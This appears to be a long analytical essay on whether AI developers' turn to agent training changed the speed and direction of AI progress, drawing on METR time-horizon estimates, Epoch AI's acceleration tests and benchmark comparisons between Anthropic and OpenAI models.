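By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if papers used them 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The five-dataset task would show a slightly larger rise if its datasets had previously been used 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 times.

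Most research communities had created more datasets than they borrowed, but their papers used the borrowed ones more. Only about 7% of image-generation papers used datasets made for that task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Researchers want scores they can compare with everyone else's, so a new benchmark doesn't guarantee new research.

This evidence describes a trend, without a comparison group of fields where nobody introduced benchmarks. Volunteers compiled part of the catalogue, and its labels can be noisy. The trend was also weaker for language tasks, where the estimated change switches sign in some versions of the statistical model. Since modern agents developed from language models, the average for machine learning may overstate the crowding in the research that led directly to them.

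Concentration also has benefits. Koch and colleagues point out that a shared dataset lets researchers agree on what counts as progress without waiting for slower kinds of review, and that this helped turn machine learning into a field of rapid discovery. Concentration could therefore speed up progress on the chosen tasks while other tasks fall behind.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI papers posted online from across the field and found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities and were more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, on social and ethical questions, and on uses such as health.

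A stagnating measure of diversity is weaker evidence of narrowing than a falling one, and a company doing a narrow range of research doesn't prove that it narrowed anyone else's research. Researchers everywhere may have moved to deep learning because it worked better. Results since 2020 make this quite plausible, because the neglected methods didn't produce anything like today's models.

Variety in research seems to have mattered at least once, though, since the language models that agents needed came from outside the fashionable work on game-playing agents. Whatever today's agents lack could also come from a neglected line of research, and nobody can say in advance which one.

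### What carries over to agents

AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than the biologists Myers studied. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and that years of specialised training limit which new ideas a scientist can take up. Someone who has trained chat models can train agents with much of the same code, mathematics and hardware. Managers at AI companies can also reassign teams, whereas most academic scientists choose their own subjects. A given effort to steer research should therefore change the direction of AI research more than Myers's figures imply.

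Researchers who change topics still have to learn the new one. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,195 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning shaped how they moved between topics. Physicists with diverse connections tended to change their interests more, while those with powerful connections or stable institutions tended to change them less. Computer vision experts may likewise hesitate to move into agent research because of how much they would have to learn.

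AI companies can easily afford such costs. Anthropic reportedly considered spending $1 billion on training environments. At Myers's price of an extra $1 million per scientist per year, that would pay to shift the research direction of 1,000 biomedical scientists by one standard deviation for a year.

If AI researchers can change topic in a few months, they will soon take up a neglected opportunity once it starts to look good. An early push would then bring progress forward by less than it would in biology, where rivals need years to retrain and re-equip. Researchers could also leave just as quickly, so a shift towards agents might be easier to reverse than the wartime shift in American invention.

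The patent study's estimate is too optimistic for AI because computing power is scarce. An extra $10 million for one area of biology is small relative to the market for staff and materials, so it hardly affects other areas. AI companies can't all buy extra advanced chips at once, so in the short run much of the computing power for agents has to come from other AI research. This reduces the gain in overall pace and increases the change of direction.

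New people also achieve less if they have to share the same chips. Suppose research output depends equally on the number of researchers $L$ and the amount of computing power $K$:

$$\text{output} = \sqrt{L \times K}$$

With $K$ fixed, 40% more researchers would produce only 18% more output, since $\sqrt{1.4} \approx 1.18$. The equal weights are invented, but in any formula where chips matter, output would grow by a smaller percentage than headcount. The gain would be larger over several years if demand for agents led to more chips.

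AI research should change direction faster and further than the fields in the prize studies, because a few companies lead it. Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics had 40% more papers than similar topics after ten years, as thousands of scientists and students made separate decisions. In AI, a few executives can move most of the field's computing power within a year. They watch the same rivals and customers, so they are likely to move in the same direction. That raises the risk that research will narrow, and it may leave researchers with no similar company that ignored agents to use as a comparison.

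Hill and Stein's finding about quality is harder to apply to AI. AI companies race at least as hard as structural biologists, which suggests more rushed work. But a company that sells a poor agent can lose the customer, while a poor structure mostly harms scientists other than the one who deposited it. Hill and Stein's estimate may therefore overstate how much racing damages the parts of a product that buyers can judge. It is more likely to understate the damage to safety testing, where much of the harm from a mistake falls on the public and no shared archive records how well each company did the work.

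## Capability trends before and after the turn to agent training

In other sciences, grants and prizes changed what researchers studied more reliably than how fast they made progress. In AI, capabilities have also grown faster on most broad measures since 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning at scale to train models to reason and act. The timing is consistent with agent training contributing to the faster growth, but several other changes happened in the same months.

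### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Two or three lucky releases can make a graph of AI progress seem to bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by testing how well each candidate curve predicts the performance of later models.

The study, published in April 2026, uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index that combines competition problems with the much harder FrontierMath set, and an index based on the machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves of the score $y$ against time $t$ in years.

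| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Line with at most one bend | two joined lines, if the data justify a bend | The pace changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Slight, slowing acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
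| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

For the ECI, the test starts with models released up to June 2024. Epoch AI fitted each curve to these models, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. Suppose a curve predicts 132 and 134 for two new models that then score 135 and 138. The misses are 3 and 4 points, so the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2} \approx 3.5$. Flexible curves have no automatic advantage in this test, because a curve that fits chance variation in old data will usually predict new data badly.

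Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, and a single straight line did worse on all three. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump, then rose roughly two to three times as steeply as the line for non-reasoning models.

That would be both a one-time jump and a rise in pace. But on each measure several other accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Any forecast depends on which curve is right, because two straight lines mean the pace changed once and then held steady, while a quadratic means it keeps increasing. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model only 19 months before the study, which leaves little data for choosing between the curves.

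Developers also now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in daily values between record-setting models. The main conclusions held in all four.

### The measure that didn't speed up

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model can normally test and revise its work as many times as it needs. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so the gains from that training may not show up in its scores.

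If this explanation is right, longer thinking is probably not enough by itself to speed up progress everywhere. Reasoning models can also think at length before each WeirdML attempt, but progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

The evidence for this is thin, though. As Epoch AI warns, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test has little statistical power to detect a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post that converts WeirdML scores into task lengths, puts GPT-4, from June 2023, at 24 minutes (95% interval 4 to 51 minutes) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a year later, at 1.9 hours (59 minutes to 3.5 hours). The central estimates imply that task length doubled about every five months, but taking opposite ends of the two intervals gives doubling times from two months to nearly five years. Those extremes are unlikely, but even a moderate error in the estimates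 could hide a large change of pace.

Progress on WeirdML has also been fast throughout. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, not far from the pace on METR's software tasks over a similar period. So the steady trend on WeirdML doesn't mean that models trained as agents have fallen behind there. The comparison is rough because WeirdML's human completion times came from language models rather than timed experts.

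The horizon more than tripled between June and September 2024, from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.2 hours for OpenAI's o1-preview. Seven months later, it was 8.4 hours for o4-mini. This looks more like a one-time jump within the steady trend than a lasting increase in pace, though three models are too few to be sure.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, kept that long-run figure but found much faster growth among recent models.

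Part of the difference came from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR also switched to different testing software, but that had little effect.

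The old and new results don't independently confirm each other because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 attempts, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of the published data.

The tests also had few tasks left that were hard for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon depends largely on a few of these uncertain ones. Cotra made this point about the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

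The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information. (Press accounts of the update give four months for METR's original plot, but the original long-run estimate was seven.)

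If a horizon doubles every $d$ months, then over two years it grows by

$$\text{growth} = 2^{24/d}$$

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 11-fold |
| Old tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

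Starting from one-hour tasks, models on the seven-month doubling trend would reach 11-hour tasks after two years. On the 3.6-month trend, they would reach 100-hour tasks, or two and a half working weeks.

The differences between the faster estimates in the table are less certain than they look. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 113-fold and 23-fold growth over two years. Growth since 2023 has clearly been faster than the seven-month trend, but the November estimate of about 110 days falls just inside that interval, so it isn't good evidence of a further acceleration. The 89-day estimate is based on very few models, and METR gives no interval for it.

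### Was the speed-up a single catch-up?

If the faster pace is only a one-time jump, it should end once reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, the stage in which language models learn to predict text. Developers initially used very little computing power for reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a developer can increase that amount a hundredfold while only doubling the combined cost of the two stages. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the combined cost by about 50, which nobody could pay for quickly. On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

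The gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about 11 times longer than on the old trend. Reaching that length at the old pace would take another two years.

The November figure could be consistent with the prediction despite appearing to contradict it, because an average over several years responds slowly to a change. Suppose horizons doubled every 89 days through 2024 and 2025, then every seven months from January 2026. By late November they would have doubled about 9.7 times in 35 months, or about once every 3.6 months on average. If the November estimate covers all of those years, the slowdown that the catch-up explanation predicts could have happened without being visible in it.

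Time horizons are a better test. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, the best model a year later would have reached about 17 hours. A horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, implies a doubling time of roughly four months over that year.

This comparison has two weak points. First, the horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the previous change of tasks had moved one model's estimate by 55%. If the new tasks inflated the November horizon by that much, the doubling time would be a little over five months. Second, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 12 hours. If that were its true horizon, the year's growth would fit a seven-month doubling time almost exactly. The evidence therefore leans against a return to the old pace by November 2026, without ruling it out, and the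 prediction could still come true in 2027.

Earlier evidence raises doubts about a large burst from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaling up this training might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he found that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. This was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but he found no very large jumps despite large increases in reinforcement learning. His estimates used METR's old tasks and few models, and the best model's horizon rose again before the end of the year.

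The overall pace can also stay the same while the effect of reinforcement learning fades, if another source of growth replaces it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because AI systems help with the research. If this is right, a steady doubling time in 2026 could combine a fading catch-up from reinforcement learning with new growth from AI-assisted research. Mowshowitz adds that, from public models alone, one could instead argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of rate.

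### How far the time-horizon scale can be trusted

A doubling time is useful only if doublings at different points on the scale mean roughly the same thing. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Replacing it with a flexible curve improved predictions on unseen groups of tasks by all twelve of their measures.

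The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI, so a small improvement in a model can raise its horizon a lot. METR's estimates crossed this range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. That period overlaps with the one in which growth seemed to accelerate, so the acceleration might come from an uneven scale.

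Nguyen and Fithian's own results suggest that the steeper trend reflects faster growth in ability on these tasks, even if some horizons in minutes are wrong. Besides horizons, their method gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. When rescaled to match METR's published horizons, these scores were almost identical to them. By assuming a straight line across the flat stretch, METR had more or less measured ability by accident.

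They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They are more concerned about longer tasks, since METR's data stopped at about 30 hours. Difficulty might rise steeply beyond that point or hardly at all. If it levels off between one week and one month, a modest improvement in a model could appear as a fourfold rise in its horizon. This affects the November update more than earlier ones, because its leading models have horizons beyond the old range.

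The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats its average of the successful times for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

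If every horizon estimate is half its true value, correcting the error raises the whole line on the graph without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data can't be used to test this. If so, their quick times would make hard tasks seem shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates.

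### Several changes at the same time

Epoch AI found a clear change of pace around the arrival of reasoning models, but calls its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models imperfect. Over the same few months, developers made models write out their reasoning, let them use far more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic's first model that operated a computer came out a month after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Splitting a list of record-setting models by type is therefore nearly the same as splitting it by date, so the comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time.

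Dividing the total gain among these changes is especially difficult because two of them reinforce each other. Reinforcement learning trains a model to use longer thinking, and longer thinking helps the model find the correct solutions that reinforcement learning rewards.

Progress on the mathematics index sped up, even though a model can do well on it without browsing a website or managing a long project. An emphasis on agents therefore can't fully explain the speedup, unless training on agent tasks also made models much better at competition problems. A more likely common cause is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which developers used for both mathematics and programming.

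That explanation also fits WeirdML, since developers hadn't aimed much of this training at its unusual conditions. But developers had reason to use this method even without an interest in agents. So the emphasis on agents might explain how quickly the method spread to office work and software, but only part of the original acceleration.

Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers deliberately targeted and where a program can check answers. These measures would barely show it if progress in law, management and scientific judgement had stayed at its old pace.

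### Work without an automatic check

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this other work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

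It is hard to train models to design evaluations or write philosophical arguments. Researchers learn whether an evaluation is useful by using it, which may take months, and a philosophical argument has no answer key. If a training run needs 100,000 attempts and an expert spends half an hour grading each one, the grading takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. By contrast, a program can run the tests for a piece of code in seconds.

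The results are therefore what one would expect if the speed-up depends on fast, clear feedback, but they don't establish it, because a single round of tests measures how good models are, not how quickly they are improving. In 2023, for example, agents were far worse than people at web tasks, but they then improved rapidly. People also find it difficult to design useful evaluations, so the models' failure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals METR's staff would accept. When METR had software maintainers judge bug fixes, the maintainers rejected nearly a third of those written by humans.

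Records of ordinary work inside AI companies suggest a wider gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons from METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. He uses horizons at an 80% success rate because a tool that fails half the time is often not much help. For the best models in September 2026, METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

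Some of this gap may come from the conversion. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from ECI scores, and horizons at 80% are sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. In the notation used earlier for METR's curve, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a 10-hour horizon at 80% if $\beta = 1$, but only a 2.5-hour horizon if $\beta = 0.5$. Until March 2026, METR mistakenly included an extra penalty when fitting these curves. Even a fourfold error would leave most of a 133-fold gap unexplained.

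Other differences could explain more of the gap. Some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses, and employees may give agents the work they find hardest to specify. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. This is more direct evidence about pace than the gap is, but it covers only five months at one company. Developers can't easily turn an employee's request into a training environment because it often lacks both the complete instructions and the fixed scoring method of a METR task.

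## Comparing developers with different priorities

Every leading developer now trains agents, so there is no leading developer without such training to compare them with. But some have emphasized it more than others, and Anthropic has focused on agents that write software. If emphasis affects the direction of progress, Anthropic's Claude models should be unusually good at agent tasks and less impressive at other tasks.

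Comparing developers with different priorities is a natural experiment, meaning that no researcher assigned them to groups. In the best natural experiments, chance determines the groups, as with the NIH's budgets. But Anthropic chose its priorities, and may have chosen coding partly because its models were already good at it. The comparison can therefore show whether priorities and abilities are correlated, but it is much weaker evidence of which came first.

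### What is left after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such differences with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a large table of numbers. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases.

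The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. In a table of school marks, the first component might be close to each pupil's average, and the second might separate pupils who are better at languages from those who are better at science.

For AI models, the first component captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar. Among the main benchmarks, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23. A model that scores high on this component tends to do better on all the benchmarks, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

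The second component has both positive and negative weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
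| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Suppose a model is one unit above average on The Agent Company and OSWorld, and one unit below on VPCT and FrontierMath Tier 4. Those four results add 0.42 + 0.35 + 0.28 + 0.26 = 1.31 to its score on the component. A model one unit above average on all four gets only 0.42 + 0.35 − 0.28 − 0.26 = 0.23, although it is the better model.

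The five models with the highest scores on this component are all Claudes, from the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The component is called "Claudiness" because of this pattern.

Epoch AI also ran the analysis on random tables of the same shape to see how large a component can get by chance. The first component was far larger than that, but the second was only borderline. I still take the second component fairly seriously, because the analysis doesn't use company names, and chance alone would rarely put five models from one company at one end and five from another company at the opposite end.

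It is less clear that the component reflects Anthropic's focus on coding. The squared weights add up to 1, so each one gives its benchmark's share of the component. The four agent benchmarks account for about 54%, the two vision benchmarks for 20% and hard mathematics for 7%. No pure coding benchmark is among the most heavily weighted. Claude stood out mostly for operating computers and doing office tasks, and its weakness was more in vision than in mathematics.

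The timing also makes the cause unclear. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the second-highest score on the component, but it came out four months before Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. Anthropic may have been working towards agents well before it had a product, or the June model may have had this profile for other reasons and Anthropic then built on that strength. Some of the June model's scores may also be estimates. If Epoch AI's method estimated them from the scores of later Claude models, the Claude models would look more alike than they are.

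### Claude's record in software and mathematics

Coding and mathematics allow a more direct comparison because Epoch AI calculates a separate score for each. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the difficulty and slope that the general index gives each benchmark, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, and relatively worse on the other benchmarks.

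Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that Claude models did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores predicted. The software advantage held across most generations, including recent models. The mathematics gap seemed to be narrowing, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI.

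A month later, Claude had closed the gap on FrontierMath and taken the lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's new model scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%.

Some of that jump could come from changes to the benchmark, because Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. If Opus 4.5 was tested on the old version and no model could solve a faulty problem, a score below 10% would mean it solved fewer than about 16% of the sound problems. That is still far below 88%, so the corrections would explain only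 a small part of the jump.

OpenAI regained the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra. Vellum, a software company, reproduces a table from OpenAI's announcement that includes several Claude models. Two of Tier 4's 43 problems are public, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of the other 41.

| Model | Score on corrected Tier 4 | Problems solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |
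| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | about 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |

Both changes of lead therefore depended on four or five problems. Tier 4 also can't provide much more information about the best models, because so few of its problems remain unsolved. Claude's lead in June is more convincing than OpenAI's in September because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

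Results on harder problems don't settle the comparison either. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and two earlier OpenAI models solved none.

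If Fable 5.1 were as capable as Astra, with a 2-in-68 chance of solving each problem, it would still have solved none about 13% of the time. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. For one earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI adds that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which disclose little about how they got them. Released models' scores are therefore an incomplete guide to which company is best at mathematics.

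Measured against its own general ability, Claude's present position is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises results from September:

| Model | General ECI | Math-ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Fable 5.1 scored three points higher on software than it did overall, so it must have scored below its overall result in some other areas, which could be mathematics, vision or something else. I think Claude's large deficit in mathematics has gone, OpenAI had a smaller lead in September, and Claude's advantage in software has lasted.

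These differences are small next to the general rise. The best ECI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra in September 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, Fable 5.1's three extra points in software equal about two and a half months of progress, and Astra's four extra points in mathematics equal a little over three. Gaps this small are also uncertain for any one model, since each domain score can rest on as few as two benchmarks. Claude's advantage in software across successive generations is better evidence than the gap for any one model.

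Even the advantage in software doesn't appear in every test. On the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Vellum lists 68.1 for Fable 5, 67.2 for Fable 5.1 and 67.0 for Astra, and calls the result effectively a three-way tie. OpenAI may have caught up at coding agents, much as Anthropic did at mathematics.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why so many scores rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of those abilities.

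AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo could only play the board game Go. Early language models, trained on ordinary web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

If the deep explanation is right, Anthropic's work on coding would also improve Claude's mathematics without extra work, so an emphasis on agents could change the pace of progress but hardly its direction. If the contingent explanation is right, a team that builds coding environments improves coding, but mathematics doesn't improve until somebody works on it. The direction of progress would then depend quite closely on where developers spend their money.

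Claude's uneven profile supports the contingent explanation, though Epoch AI considers it weak evidence. Heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy an environment for each industry if training in one improved performance in the others. But they might be buying those environments and getting broad improvement as well.

Correlations between benchmarks are another way to compare the explanations. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated how similarly each pair ranks the models that took both. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

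$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the benchmarks rank the models identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

If abilities were entirely separate and developers worked on them at different times, the second figure should be much lower than the first. It is only slightly lower, which seems to support the deep explanation. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so a difference of 0.11 is about the effect of one swap.

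The wide range of release dates also raises both figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank the later model higher, however many abilities had improved in between. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be fairer, but they differ less in general ability, so chance affects the ranking more.

Researchers have also built a multi-skill version of the index, which rates each model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than a single ability does, so using one number loses information. FrontierMath depends mainly on the science ability and SWE-bench Pro on the agent one, which fits the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

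This supports the contingent explanation less than it first appears to. The researchers included people as well as models, and people easily solve visual puzzles that many models fail, so some of the extra abilities may describe how people differ from AI. Only 6% of the table contained scores. Repeated calculations gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Even statistically distinct abilities could improve through the same training.

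As a better test, Epoch AI's original analysis suggested finding a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer would have trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what developers train on. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes one attempt, which uses puzzles from a game that Epoch AI hasn't disclosed. Models have improved at these puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained on that game. Models also rebuild software nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones.

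These results count against an extreme contingent view in which models learn only what developers invest in. But they cover games and programming, which have clear rules. Epoch AI still regards the question as open, particularly for tasks that are hard to check.

The two explanations can also both be partly right. Claude's rise from under 10% to 88% on Tier 4 fits either one. Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, or its models may have become generally capable enough to solve the problems. A record of how much mathematics Anthropic used in training each model would help to decide between them, but the company does not disclose this.

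### Other differences between the companies

The main contrast is between Anthropic and OpenAI, which differ in much more than their interest in agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on computing power at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose spending on computing power grows that fast might catch up in mathematics without changing its priorities.

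Claude may be weak at vision because Anthropic had little interest in video, rather than because of a tradeoff with its strength at agent tasks.

Independent scores for Claude also depend on how testers treat refusals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when safety filters flagged a prompt, most testers of Fable 5 got no answer. They could either count that as a failure, which makes Fable 5 look less capable than it is, or send the prompt to the older Opus 4.8, which mixes two models in one score.

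The choice of benchmarks can bias the comparison in either direction. Epoch AI suspects that tests leading models fail attract the most attention, while tests they pass easily are soon forgotten. That makes the models look more uneven than they are, which favours the contingent explanation. But Epoch AI also prefers widely used benchmarks for its index, which every developer has the most reason to work on. If they all do, the scores rise together and look like the result of one general ability.

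A shared push towards agents would be invisible for a similar reason. If every developer had doubled its work on agents in the same month, agent scores would have risen for all new models at once, and much of that rise would have counted as general capability. The domain scores wouldn't show it either, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The gap of two or three months of progress between Claude's software and general scores reflects, at most, how much more Anthropic emphasised software than its rivals did, and excludes any effect the turn to agents had on all developers.

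## Experiments on agent software and agent training

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in many ways, but researchers can change one thing in an experiment and hold the rest fixed. They have run the same model in different scaffolds and tested the same model before and after extra training on agent tasks. These experiments give the clearest evidence of how work on agents affects a model, though they don't show what the same effort would have achieved on something else.

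### The same model in different software

A university group that can't afford to train a large model can still write a scaffold for one. If scaffolds accounted for much of what agents can do, work by such groups could speed up progress considerably.

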